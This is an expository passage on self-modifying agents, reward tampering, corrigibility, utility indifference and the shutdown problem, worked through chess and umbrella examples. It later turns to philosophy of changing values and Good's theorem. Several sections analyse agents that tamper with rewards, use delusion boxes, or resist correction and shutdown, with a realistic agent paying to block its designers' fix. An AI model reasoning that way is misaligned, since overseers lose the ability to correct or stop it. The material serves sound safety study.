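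*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* reports an experiment in which a standard reinforcement learner quickly discovered how to tamper with the rewards in the rocks-and-diamonds world. An agent that judged the future by its current reward function did not tamper with them. The standard learner seemed to do better when the two were compared only by the reward they collected.

### Why the ignorant agent is indifferent

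For Theorem 15, take two policies that are identical except at one history, where they take the same world action but install different successors. The percepts and utilities don't depend on which successor the agent installs, and the formula assumes that the same policy keeps acting either way, so every term in the two sums is the same and the policies' ignorant values are equal.

The chess agent faces this tie because it expects a utility of 6 whether or not it rewrites itself. Its tie-breaking rule decides what it does, but any small side benefit would also settle the choice. If typing the command brought an extra 0.01 of utility on the present step, the ignorant agent would type it, expecting 6.01 but getting 1.51.

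Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent could maximise the ignorant value function even if it had an accurate model of how its code affects its behaviour. More often, agents maximise it because they have a design like AIXI's, in which actions affect the world but never the agent itself. Some later designs deliberately use the resulting indifference to make agents accept a change of utility.

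### Why the realistic agent makes only harmless changes

Theorem 16 concerns an agent whose initial policy maximises the realistic value under u. The agent may replace its policy many times, but at each step its current policy picks an action with the same realistic value, under the original u, as the action the initial policy would have picked.

The proof goes forward one step at a time. Suppose today's policy picks the best action by u, but that action installs a successor that picks a worse action by u than it could after some percept e′. Installing the initial policy instead would do at least as well after every percept and strictly better after e′. Since ρ gives every percept a probability above zero, installing the initial policy would also do better on average, which contradicts the assumption that today's action was the best. So tomorrow's policy also picks the best action by u, and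 the same argument applies to each day after that.

The requirement that every percept have a positive probability affects which successor the agent chooses. Suppose a successor to the chess agent would play normally unless it received one strange message, which has a probability of 0.001, and would then lose 5 units of utility. Choosing this successor lowers expected utility by 0.9 × 0.001 × 5 = 0.0045. A perfect maximiser will therefore refuse it, though an imperfect one might miss so small a difference. If the message had a probability of zero, choosing the successor would not lower expected utility, and the agent might well choose it.

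Under the theorem, the agent can still change itself. It may replace its program with a faster one that makes the same moves, or replace u with u/2, which ranks every plan in the same order. Theorem 16 shows that, under its assumptions, designers don't need to prevent bad changes by adding a penalty for self-modification to the utility function. A blanket penalty would also rule out useful rewrites, and it may be hard to specify in advance which ones to allow.

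Everitt and colleagues admit that it is "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well, since the realistic value function calculates the same quantity they use to measure performance. The theorem also shows that the agent's successors will perform well, however many times it rewrites itself. This holds only if the agent itself decides on the changes, which it doesn't in the letter game.

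### What the theorem leaves out

Theorem 16 holds only for the histories the agent's own choices lead to. A chess agent that never opens with its f-pawn loses nothing by installing a successor that would resign after that opening. This is harmless as long as the agent always follows its policy, but not if it sometimes makes random moves, as many learning algorithms do to explore.

The theorem also assumes modification independence, which can fail when others can observe an agent's utility function. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* that changing the function can then benefit the agent even by its present standards, because a different utility function may make it easier to promise, bargain or resist blackmail.

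The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what its changes do, which Everitt and colleagues name as the next assumption to relax. Suppose the chess agent finds a command that it believes will speed up its program, but that has a 1 per cent chance of ruining its utility function. Ruin would lower utility by 6 − 1.5 = 4.5, so the expected loss is 0.045, and the agent will type the command if the extra speed adds more utility than that. Its calculation is correct given its beliefs, but its belief about the command may be wrong, and the theorem does not rule out that error.

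Finally, the theorem covers changes to the utility function but not to its inputs. A realistic chess agent won't set its utility to the constant 1, but it may still hack the chess program to always send a reward of 1. This is a real gain by the agent's own utility function, which is just the latest reward.

Ring and Orseau modelled such shortcuts as a "delusion box", a device that lets the agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. They showed how confident a reward maximiser must be that the box exists before it will use it. Let P be the probability that the box exists, and suppose the agent would average a reward of 0.6 without using it, as in the chess example. Using the box is worth at least P, because the box gives a reward of 1 if it exists. Not using it is worth at most 0.6P + (1 − P), even if the agent gets full reward in every world without a box. The agent will therefore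 use the box if P exceeds 1/1.4, or about 71 per cent.

### Hibbard's earlier proposition

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a way to keep agents from using the delusion box. The agent first learns a model of its environment, and its utility function then refers to things in that model instead of to its raw observations. In one of his examples, the agent gets utility 1 when its last action matches a variable in the environment. If it observes the variable, it can predict the value on three steps out of four and guess on the rest, for an average utility of 0.875. The agent doesn't fake its observations, because it would then have to guess on every step and would average 0.5.

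But an agent like this might still rewrite its utility function into one that rewards faking. Hibbard meant his Proposition 4 to rule that out. He considers policies that return both an action and the policy to use next. He values each policy by the present utility function, taking into account the later actions of its successors. His agent always picks the action and next policy that together have the highest value. The proposition is that, under his assumptions, the agent chooses itself as its successor after every history.

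Hibbard argues by contradiction. If some other policy were strictly better as a successor, then after at least one observation it would have to achieve more value than the original agent could from that point. But the original agent picks the action and successor with the highest value at every history, so no policy can achieve more.

Hibbard assumes that the discount factor is constant, that the environment can neither read nor overwrite the agent's program, and that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement. If its current policy is tied for best, the agent keeps it. Hibbard thought this rule reasonable because there is little point in a rewrite that brings no benefit, and Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has the same rule.

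Everitt and colleagues object that Hibbard's result relies too heavily on this assumption. Hibbard shows that there is an optimal policy that never modifies itself, but there may be others, equally good by the same value function, that do. The same is true even of ignorant agents. The ignorant chess agent values both options at 6, so if it always breaks ties in favour of staying as it is, it will leave its utility function alone without having noticed any danger.

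Theorem 16 holds however ties are broken, so every optimal realistic policy makes only changes that leave its performance intact. This guarantee is stronger than one that covers only a well-chosen policy, and it helps a designer who may not control how a large program breaks ties.

### The Simpleton Gambit

In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) used the Simpleton Gambit to test whether different kinds of agent would modify themselves to their own detriment. Heinisch later adapted this test. In their companion paper, Orseau and Ring call agents "mortal" if they can turn themselves into Simpletons, because such agents can rewrite their code so that it no longer optimises their utility function.

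In this setting, the environment can read the agent's code but cannot change it. The environment could therefore check whether the agent has become a Simpleton and reward it accordingly. That breaks modification independence, so Theorem 16 no longer applies.

Suppose the chess agent can become a Simpleton and receive a reward of 1 per step, starting with the next step. The realistic agent values this at 0.6 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.6 and staying as it is at 6, so it accepts. This is the right choice by its original utility function, which counts only reward. The designers may disagree, because they wanted an agent that plays chess.

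Heinisch's version of the gambit is closer to the bug in the chess interface. The realistic agent refuses it, as Agent 4 did, but the hedonistic agent accepts both versions.

AlexMennen points out that an agent that wrongly believes it has received such an offer will do very badly, because it can't act further to recover. If the reward never arrives, the chess agent gets 0.6 on the present step and, we assume, nothing afterwards. If the offer is genuine with probability p, accepting is worth 0.6 + 9p, so the realistic agent should accept only if p is above 0.6.

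### Resistance to correction

All of this assumes that the initial utility function is right. If it isn't, the realistic agent will resist correction. Suppose the designers of the chess agent realize they should have rewarded games that teach beginners something, and want to install a corrected utility function. By the old function, the corrected agent would earn only 0.3 a step from the next step on. The realistic agent values the correction at 0.6 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.3, compared with 6 for staying as it is, so it would give up as much as 2.7 to prevent the change.

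The agent makes the same calculation that led it to refuse the bug, because both changes replace u with something that leads to less u. To treat them differently, it would need some reason, within u or outside it, to care about what the designers meant.

Everitt and colleagues list resistance to correction first among the drawbacks of realistic agents, and two others follow from the same reasoning. Exploring an unfamiliar environment often lowers expected utility in the short run, so if designers add random exploration to a realistic agent, it may rewrite itself to stop exploring. If they build an agent to learn what they want by replacing u as evidence comes in, it will prefer to stop learning and keep its original u.

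## Value functions that accept a change of utility

The realistic chess agent would give up 2.7 units of utility to stop its designers from correcting it. An agent that accepted the correction would need a different value function. Such an agent could be unsure what its utility function is, receive compensation for the change, plan as though the change won't happen, or give some weight to what its later selves will want. Each of these weakens the motive to resist correction, but usually also weakens some motive the designers wanted to keep.

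### Uncertainty about utility

In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed an agent that starts out not knowing its own utility function and has to learn it. The agent has a set of candidate functions u and a rule P(u | h), which gives the probability that each candidate is the right one after history h. It scores a history by the weighted average of the candidates:

U(h) = Σ_u P(u | h) u(h)

U(hae) replaces u(hae) in the recursion for Q. Suppose the chess agent thinks its designers are equally likely to want victories or good lessons for beginners. If it wins and the designers complain that nobody learned anything, its probability that they want lessons might rise to 0.9, and U would then score that history mostly by how much beginners learned.

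U is one fixed function, even though the agent's utility function appears to change. Its only input is the history, and the weights P(u | h) are a step in the calculation. The successor map returns the same pair every time, just as in ordinary learning. The theorem about realistic agents therefore applies to U as to any other utility function. The agent will protect the rule P it uses to choose between the candidate utility functions, but it has no special attachment to any candidate u.

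Whether this agent wants to learn depends on which history determines the weights. Armstrong shows this with an example from a comedy sketch. An agent gives even odds to two utility functions, one that counts cakes and one that counts deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. Before choosing, it can ask which utility function is right and get a conclusive answer.

If the agent doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, half the time it hears "cake" and bakes one, and half the time it hears "death" and causes three. If it scores each outcome by the weights it will have after the answer, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it asks. If it instead scores every future by its present weights, using Σ_u P(u | h) u(h′) for each later history h′, the cake counts for only 0.5 and the three deaths for 1.5, whatever the answer was. Asking is then worth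 the average of these, which is 1. This is less than the 1.5 from not asking, so the agent prefers not to ask.

With present weights, each new piece of evidence gives the agent a different utility function, so, like a realistic agent, it resists learning. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* notes that in the extreme case the agent would rewrite itself to remove its ability to learn.

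Using the later weights doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose the agent has worked out that the answer will be "cake", but its weights stay at even odds until it actually hears this. Asking is now worth 1 and not asking is still worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask. Armstrong traces this to a failure that ordinary beliefs don't have. If you know that tomorrow's evidence will convince you of something, you should already believe it. He calls the matching requirement for values "conservation of expected ethics":

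E[P(u | h′) | h, a] = P(u | h)

Here h′ is the history after action a, and the equation must hold for every candidate u and every action. An agent that meets this requirement can expect to learn something, but it can't predict which way its weights will move on average. In the example, it would already be certain about cake, so it would bake one whether or not it asked and would gain nothing by staying silent.

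Even this equation isn't quite enough. Suppose the agent will be able to make either three of one thing or one of the other, but doesn't know yet which is easier. If it doesn't ask which is right, it will make three of whichever turns out to be easier, for an expected utility of 1.5. If it expects to hear that the harder one is right, asking is worth only 1. Before it knows which is harder, cake and death are still equally likely to be right, so the equation holds, but the agent avoids asking. Armstrong therefore requires the equation to hold given any fact, such as the fact that cakes are easier. He says he doesn't know how to build such an agent and that the condition may be too strong to be useful.

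An agent may also be able to manufacture evidence about its utility function. In a chess example from *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, the agent gives probability 2/3 to a utility function that scores losing at −1, and 1/3 to one that scores losing at 1. Both score a neutral position at 0. If the agent loses on purpose and rigs its sensor to report a reward of 1, only the second function fits the evidence, and the agent becomes certain of it. The agent therefore values this plan at 1 and the neutral position at 0.

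The proposed remedy allows the agent to take an action only if it expects each reward with the same probability that its candidate utility functions imply. After a loss, the candidates imply a reward of −1 with probability 2/3, but a rigged sensor would never report that reward, so the constraint excludes the plan. A loss with an accurate sensor is worth −2/3 + 1/3 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position. In a simulation with 20 states, an ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state with a rigged sensor. Under most settings, the constrained agent could choose only states with accurate sensors. The proof covers an agent that acts once, and extending it to a sequence of actions remained an open problem.

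None of this helps if the designers got the learning rule wrong. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent that must maximise people's inner satisfaction but is unsure what satisfies them. Its programmers expect that they can simply tell it when they are unhappy. The agent would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist if the programmers tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people. Its designers can change its mind about u only in the ways that P allows, and if they try to replace P, they face the same resistance as the designers of the realistic chess agent.

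### Compensation for the change

Armstrong's other approach lets the utility function really change and pays the agent for the difference. Suppose the agent now has the utility function u, and a signal will tell it to switch to v. The signal passes through a random event that almost always lets it through. Write u→v for the case in which the switch happens, and u→u for the very unlikely case in which the signal fails and the agent keeps u for good. When the switch happens, the agent's utility becomes:

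v − E(v | u→v) + E(u | u→u)

The first expectation cancels whatever the agent expected to gain under v. The second gives it what it would have expected if it had kept u. Both are constants once the agent has switched, so they don't affect which action is best, and from then on the agent maximises v.

In the chess example, the agent again earns 0.6 on the present step, and γ = 0.9. If nobody corrects it, it can expect 6 by u from the next step on. If the designers install v, the later play will be worth 3 by u and, we assume, 8 by v. The compensated utility from the next step on is then v − 8 + 6, which the agent expects to be 6.

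| How the agent scores play after the correction | Value with the correction | Value without it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| By u | 0.6 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.3 | 6 | Pays up to 2.7 to prevent it |
| By v | 0.6 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.8 | 6 | Pays up to 1.8 to bring it about |
| By v, with compensation | 0.6 + 0.9 × 6 = 6 | 6 | Pays nothing either way |

The agent in the middle row is also dangerous. Soares and colleagues point out that if an agent values shutdown too highly, it may deliberately do harm so that somebody shuts it down. Compensation removes this motive, along with the hedonistic agent's reason for choosing an easy utility function. If the agent got the designers to install the constant 1 instead of v, it would expect 10 under the new function, but the formula would reduce this to 10 − 10 + 6 = 6.

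The compensation has to change as events change what the agent can expect. The LessWrong forum page *utility indifference* describes an earlier version by Armstrong as the first proposed solution to the shutdown problem, though an unsuccessful one. That version added a single number, the difference between the best the agent could expect under each of two utility functions. But as Soares and colleagues note, an agent that starts out indifferent to shutdown will have something to lose from it after winning the lottery.

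Armstrong proved that, before the switch, the compensated agent picks the action that would be best by u if the signal were going to fail. For example, suppose the agent can gain 5 units of u today or 7 next week, and the switch will happen in between. It waits for the 7, but by next week it has switched to v and no longer wants them, so it gets neither.

The agent also places no value on its later self's prospects. For example, a plan might raise expected u by 0.01 but destroy everything of value according to v, lowering expected v from 8 to 0. The agent's compensated utility after the switch would be v − 0 + 6.01, which has an expected value 0.01 higher than before, so the agent would carry out the plan. Armstrong accepts that indifference requires this and concedes that it may be undesirable.

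The same arithmetic defeats the shutdown button that Soares and colleagues studied. In their model, an agent acts, observes whether anyone has pressed the button, and acts again. U_N is its normal utility function and U_S one that favours shutting down. They combine the two as follows:

U = U_N, if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a], if somebody does

Here a is the agent's first action. An agent with this utility function shuts down when somebody presses the button, and in the simple cases considered first, it won't give up any utility to prevent or cause a press. But suppose it is about to write software to run the heavy machinery on a building site. With a little extra work, it could make the machines stop when somebody presses the button. It won't do even a minute of that work, because it expects the same utility whether or not somebody presses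 the button.

The other flaw comes from conditioning on "no press" in the formula. Suppose U_N gives 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so E[U_N | no press] is 10. If the coin lands tails, the arm presses the button and the agent receives compensation that also averages 10. The agent therefore values the arm at 10 and builds it, although the arm has no effect on the coin.

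Soares and colleagues compared this to "managing the news", a standard criticism of decision theories that treat an action as good because it would be evidence of good outcomes. They thought that reasoning differently about what would happen if the button were not pressed might fix it. They were less hopeful about the building site, because that flaw follows from the compensation itself.

### Planning as though nothing will change

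The "TI-ignoring" agent in Everitt and colleagues' work on reward tampering reaches a similar indifference without compensation, because it plans as if it will stay in control:

Q_t(h, a) = E_ρ[u_t(hae) + γ max_a′ Q_t(hae, a′)]

The subscript t marks the time at which the agent is planning. If its utility function changes from u_t to u_{t+1}, the agent discards its plan at the next step and makes a new one using u_{t+1}. The formula is the same as for an agent that is ignorant of the change, but here the designers chose it on purpose.

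This agent values the chess correction at 6, the same as being left alone, because it assumes that it will play as well by u after the correction as before. In the grid world with rocks and diamonds, this assumption is why the agent had no reason to avoid the user who would correct its rewards.

Armstrong rejected a cruder version of this idea, in which designers make an agent believe that nobody will ever press its off button. This false belief about the world would have unpredictable effects on everything else the agent infers. The TI-ignoring agent can correctly believe that the button will be pressed. Its only false assumption is about who will choose its later actions, and it uses this assumption only for planning.

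Soares and colleagues proved that the compensated agent chooses its first action exactly like a U_N maximiser that believes nobody will press the button, which is why it builds the arm in the coin example. The TI-ignoring agent, by contrast, allows that the coin may land tails and the arm may press the button, and it scores that outcome at 0 by U_N. It values building the arm the same as watching, at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so it has no reason to build the arm.

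It otherwise has the same faults as the compensated agent. It will wait for the 7 units of u that its later self won't collect, and it won't spend any effort on what its later self will want.

It also can't distinguish a correction to its utility function from damage to it. Like the ignorant agent, it would trigger the bug in the chess interface for any small side benefit. A rover designed this way would steer around a rock that might break its wheel, because a broken wheel would make its later driving worse according to its present utility function, but it wouldn't steer around a rock that would only scramble the memory that stores that function. The designers would have to protect that memory themselves or give the agent a separate reason to protect it.

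### Giving several selves a say

People face these problems too, and can't easily install a compensating term. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, asks how a person should choose when their values will change, and argues for combining the utilities of their different selves in a weighted average. In a simple form:

V(a) = Σ_s P(s) Σ_i w_i u_i(a, s)

Here s is a possible state of the world, u_i is the utility function of self i, and the weights w_i add up to 1. The selves can include past ones. One of Pettigrew's characters, Blandine, wanted for years to play in a band and now wants only to study physics. Any weight on her past self counts in favour of the band, even though her present self doesn't want to join it.

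Another agent, Aneri, has to choose between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. She currently values conformity slightly more than directing her own work. The conservation job would suit her current values, and police work would frustrate her. But people's values tend to adapt to their jobs, and if she joins the police she'll probably come to value conformity more. Police work would then suit her new values very slightly better than conservation suits her current ones.

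Pettigrew gives no numbers at this point, so suppose that her present self scores conservation at 10 and police work at 4, and that her later police self would score police work at 11. If she takes the conservation job, her values stay the same and the option is worth 10. If she joins the police, and her present self has weight w and her later self 1 − w, the option is worth 4w + 11(1 − w) = 11 − 7w. She should join only if w is less than 1/7.

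With w = 1, Aneri judges the future entirely by her present utility, as the realistic agent does, while with w = 0 she leaves the judgement to her later self. Values in between average the two, but somebody has to choose the weights, and different selves may choose different ones. If Aneri gives herself most of the weight now and her later self does the same, their averages will differ and the conflict will return.

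Sometimes the kind of value at stake suggests which of your selves should count. *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II*, a blog post, discusses three choices whose effects come in 20 years. You can pay £100 to join a waiting list for a water park that you'd love to visit now but won't enjoy by then. You can choose your country's future immigration policy, knowing that your liberal opinions will turn illiberal. Or you can accept a dream job abroad, although by then you'll value a friendship at home more than the job.

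The post recommends following your future self on the water park and your present self on immigration, because you regard the later political opinions as wrong and not just different. For the friendship, every self should count. The proposed utility function at time t adds three parts:

U_t = OU_t + Σ_i ESU_i + Σ_i MSU_i

OU_t is the value you now regard as objective, as in the immigration example, so only your present opinion of it counts. ESU_i is the value that self i puts on having a certain kind of life, such as one with a lasting friendship. MSU_i is the value of an experience to self i while it's happening, as in the water park example. The sums run over the present and future selves.

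How long you hold each opinion therefore matters. Suppose you count one self per year. For the first ten years, each self prefers the job by 1 unit, and for the next five, each prefers the friendship by 3 units. The friendship wins by 15 to 10. If the later opinion lasted only three years, the job would win by 10 to 9.

### Comparing one self's utility with another's

These sums assume that a unit of utility means the same to every self, but an ordinary utility function has no natural scale. If you double all its values or add 5 to each, it still ranks every gamble in the same order. Doubling the scores of Aneri's police self doesn't change that self's preferences, but police work now scores 22 instead of 11. Joining the police is then worth 22 − 18w, so she should join whenever w is below 2/3. If her present and later selves have equal weight, the change of scale reverses her decision.

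Pettigrew considers one remedy, the Zero-One Rule, which rescales each self's utilities so that the worst outcome gets 0 and the best gets 1. With only the two jobs to compare, Aneri's present self gives conservation 1 and police work 0, while her police self gives police work 1. Joining the police is then worth 1 − w and the conservation job is worth 1, so conservation is worth more for any positive w. The rule discards the information that police work would suit her later self slightly better than conservation suits her now. You could instead set the scale using two outcomes that matter equally to both selves, but a large enough change of values might leave no such outcomes.

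Limiting utilities to the range from 0 to 1, as Everitt and colleagues do, doesn't solve the problem, because the constant function from the chess bug is already within that range. The Zero-One Rule can't rescale this function because its best and worst outcomes have the same score.

That function also shows why weighting alone doesn't make a chess agent safe to correct. Suppose the agent gives weight 0.3 to u and 0.7 to its utility function after the change, and both functions give 0.6 for the present step.

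| Option | Value by u | Value by the later function | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay as it is | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Accept the correction | 3.3 | 7.8 | 6.45 |
| Use the bug | 1.5 | 9.6 | 7.17 |

The agent accepts the correction, but it would rather use the bug. Changing the weights doesn't help, because the agent prefers the correction to staying as it is only when the later utility function has a weight above 0.6, and it prefers the bug to the correction at any weight above 0.5. The designers could give the bug's utility function no weight, but the agent would then need a rule for recognising which changes should be given weight.

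### Judging by the first self or the last

Carroll and colleagues face the same choice from the position of a system that can change what a person wants. The system can score the person's life by their initial reward function, by the one they have at each moment, or by the one they end up with. Bob's score for an exposure to conspiracy theories flips from −100 to +100 after the first one. If leaving him alone scores 0, three exposures in a row come out like this:

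| Reward function that scores the exposures | Total for three exposures | Better to expose him? |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | No |
| Current at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Yes |
| Final | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | Yes |

An average that weights Bob's initial and final functions equally gives 0, so it doesn't settle the choice. Scoring by the final function is the most permissive of influence, because it counts even the exposure that changed Bob as a benefit. Scoring by the initial function protects him from manipulation, but it would also stop him from abandoning a mistaken view he now holds.

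Two of Pettigrew's cases show that people shouldn't simply defer to their final selves either. Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, the risk disappears. But if she conceives now, she'll probably love that child so much that she wouldn't trade them for the healthy child she could have had, so her later self will approve of a choice her present self has good reason to avoid.

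Cheragh is wondering whether to write a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise so far that her final self will wish she hadn't bothered, and if she doesn't, her final self will have her present standards and wish she had.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) proposes a utility function that evaluates outcomes at one time from the perspective of humans at another. Hibbard argues that this can stop an AI system from corrupting the source of its reward. For example, if today's people judge next year's outcomes, the system gains nothing by making next year's people easier to please. The designers still have to choose which time's perspective to use, and choosing an early one locks in opinions that people may later have good reason to abandon.

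### Utilities you can't know in advance

All the weighted averages need the later selves' utilities as inputs. The philosopher L. A. Paul doubts that people always have access to them. She describes some experiences as "epistemically transformative", because you can't know what they are like until you have them, and others as "personally transformative", because they change what you value. Becoming a parent may be both. In his preface, Pettigrew writes that he has struggled for over a decade to decide whether to adopt a child. He has watched friends become parents and come to value time with their child above time with friends, but he can't be sure that he would change in the same way.

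*L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* replies that one can assign probabilities to the possible later utilities, just as one does to states of the world. Suppose someone thinks there's a 0.7 chance that their later self would score parenthood at 12, and a 0.3 chance of 2. The expected score is 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 2 = 9, which can replace the unknown number in the weighted average.

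The evidence for such probabilities comes largely from other people's lives. Pettigrew also considers Paul's reply that a choice based on such evidence may not be authentic, or fully one's own. How much this matters depends on what you want from decision theory. According to the blog post, Paul's challenge leaves the usual consistency conditions on preferences intact and targets the idea that expected utility can justify a person's choice. A program that only has to rank its options can use the probabilities, even if a prospective parent finds them a poor reason for their choice.

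The probabilities still come from the present self's beliefs, and the ranking can depend heavily on them. Suppose childlessness is worth 8 and all the weight is on the later self. With a 0.7 chance of loving parenthood, adoption has an expected score of 9 and ranks above staying childless. If the chance is 0.5, the score falls to 7 and the ranking reverses.

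## Whose beliefs judge the future

In Pettigrew's weighted average, several selves contribute utilities, but all the probabilities come from the present self. A later self may be better placed to supply them, for example because it has read a weather forecast, or worse placed, because it has forgotten something or taken a drug. It can have the same belief in either case, so the present self has to consider how the belief came about.

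### A forecast and a fault

In this invented example, an agent's successor will decide tomorrow whether to take an umbrella. For both selves, taking it has a utility of 6 in any weather, while going without has a utility of 10 on a dry day and 0 in the rain. The present self, or evaluator, has a credence (the probability that a belief gives to a single claim) of 0.8 in rain. It values taking the umbrella at 6 and going without at 0.2 × 10 = 2. Going without would be better only if the credence in rain were below 0.4.

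Suppose a memory fault overnight will change the successor's credence in rain to 0.2, regardless of the actual weather. The successor will go without the umbrella and expect 0.8 × 10 = 8. The evaluator still gives rain a probability of 0.8, so it values that choice at 0.2 × 10 = 2.

Now suppose there is no fault, and the successor will read a forecast before deciding. With probability 0.2 the forecast is "dry", and the probability of rain is then 0.2. Otherwise it is "wet", and the probability of rain is then 0.95. The successor takes the umbrella only if the forecast is "wet". The evaluator values leaving the choice to the successor at 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.4, more than the 6 it would get by deciding now.

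A successor that has read "dry" has the same credence as one with the fault, and it makes the same choice. But the evaluator agrees with the successor that read the forecast, because conditioning its own belief on "dry" gives the same number:

ρ(rain | "dry") = ρ(rain and "dry") / ρ("dry") = 0.04 / 0.2 = 0.2

As in any ordinary learning, the successor's belief is just ρ applied to a longer history, so the recursion needs no second belief.

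The fault is different because the evaluator can't reach a credence of 0.2 by conditioning on anything it expects to observe. The successor map T has to return a new belief, ρ′, to predict that the successor will go without, but the probabilities of the weather outcomes still have to come from the evaluator's own belief, ρ. If ρ′ were used for both, the fault would seem to raise the agent's prospects from 6 to 8.

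Knowing how likely each later belief is isn't enough either. Suppose a fault sets the successor's credence at random, to 0.2 with probability 0.2 and to 0.95 otherwise. The credences and their probabilities are the same as in the forecast case, so they also average 0.8. But the credence of 0.2 is now equally likely whether or not it will rain, so going without is still worth only 2. Leaving the choice to this successor is worth 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 6 = 5.2.

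| What happens overnight | Successor's credence in rain | Value by the successor's belief (average) | Value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 | 6 | 6 |
| Forecast | 0.2 or 0.95 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Fault | 0.2 | 8 | 2 |
| Random fault | 0.2 or 0.95 | 6.4 | 5.2 |

### Why free evidence helps

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good generalized the forecast example. He proved that if gathering evidence doesn't itself reduce utility, deciding after seeing it has at least as high an expected utility, judged in advance, as deciding without it. The expected utility is strictly higher if the evidence might change the decision. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) traces the argument back to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

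The proof compares two orders of calculation. For each forecast k and each act a, multiply the probability of the forecast by the expected utility of the act after it, and call the result g(k, a). In the umbrella example, this gives:

| Forecast | Umbrella | Going without | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dry" | 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 | 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 | 1.6 |
| "Wet" | 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 4.8 |
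| Total | 6 | 2 | 6.4 |

An agent that decides now has to pick one act and take the total of its column. An agent that waits can take the larger number in each row. Adding up the largest number in each row can never give less than the largest column total:

Σ_k max_a g(k, a) ≥ max_a Σ_k g(k, a)

The two sides are equal if one act is best after every forecast. For example, a forecast that left the probability of rain at either 0.6 or 0.85 would be worth nothing, because the successor would take the umbrella in both cases. A perfect forecast would give an expected utility of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8, which is 0.8 more than with no forecast, so no forecast is worth more than 0.8 to the evaluator.

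In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms points out that the proof assumes gathering the evidence does not change the facts that matter. He illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check that it is.

The agent must also be certain that it will condition on what it learns and then choose the best act. In one of Skyrms's examples, you are a prisoner of Khan, who is about to put a worm in your brain that will make you condition on the opposite of whatever you observe. With this worm, the successor in the umbrella example would take the umbrella after "dry" and go without after "wet". Reading the forecast would then be worth 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.6, less than always going without.

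Skyrms also imagines a compulsive loser, who conditions correctly but then picks the worst act. This successor would make the same choices as the one with the worm, so reading the forecast would again be worth 1.6. Good's result also requires both selves to share a utility function. Even a correctly updated successor can be unwelcome if the environment reacts to what the successor knows.

The evidence can be uncertain. Suppose the successor sees the forecast on a distant screen and is only fairly sure that it reads "dry". Under a rule Richard Jeffrey proposed for such cases, the agent changes its probability for "dry" but keeps its probability of rain given each forecast. Graves showed in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (1989) that free information still never lowers expected utility under this rule.

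Skyrms found that the result doesn't depend on a particular rule. His version uses the value of the best available act as a function of the probability of rain. In the umbrella example, this value falls from 10 at 0 to 6 at 0.4, and then stays at 6. The graph bends upward, so a straight line between two points on it never passes below it. For example, the line from 8 (at 0.2) to 6 (at 0.95) is at 6.4 when the probability is 0.8, while the graph is at 6.

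This shows that if the successor's possible credences average 0.8, its expected utility by its own belief will average at least 6. But this also holds for the random fault, which is worth only 5.2 to the evaluator. Skyrms therefore adds the condition that if the evaluator learned only that its successor would give a claim probability r, the evaluator would also give it probability r.

### Treating a later self as an expert

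The philosopher Bas van Fraassen had proposed this condition in 1984 as a general requirement on beliefs, which he called the principle of reflection. If ρ′ is the belief you will have later, it requires that for every claim A:

ρ(A | ρ′(A) = r) = r

Someone who follows the reflection principle treats their future self as an expert on everything. Their credence today then equals the average of their possible credences tomorrow. Armstrong's "conservation of expected ethics" is the counterpart for values.

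Van Fraassen defended the principle with a Dutch book argument, which shows that anyone who breaks a rule will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Suppose the evaluator has a credence of 0.8 in rain and gives the memory fault a 50% chance. It pays a bookmaker 80p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, with a refund if the fault doesn't occur. It also bets 30p at even odds that the fault will occur. Both bets are fair by its own beliefs.

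If the fault occurs, the successor thinks the ticket is worth only 20p and sells it back for that price. The agent has lost 60p on the ticket and won 30p on the even bet. If there's no fault, the agent gets its refund and loses 30p on the bet. Either way, it ends up 30p poorer.

*Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) collects cases in which following the principle would be absurd. In an example from David Christensen, a drug called LSQ makes people 99 per cent certain that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you know that you are about to take it, the principle requires you to be 99 per cent certain now that you can fly, even though the drug's effect on your beliefs is no evidence that you can.

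In William Talbott's example, you are eating spaghetti for dinner, but you know that you will later forget this and remember only that you eat spaghetti for one dinner in ten. Your credence that you ate it tonight will then be 0.1. The reflection principle requires you to adopt that credence now, even though you are eating spaghetti.

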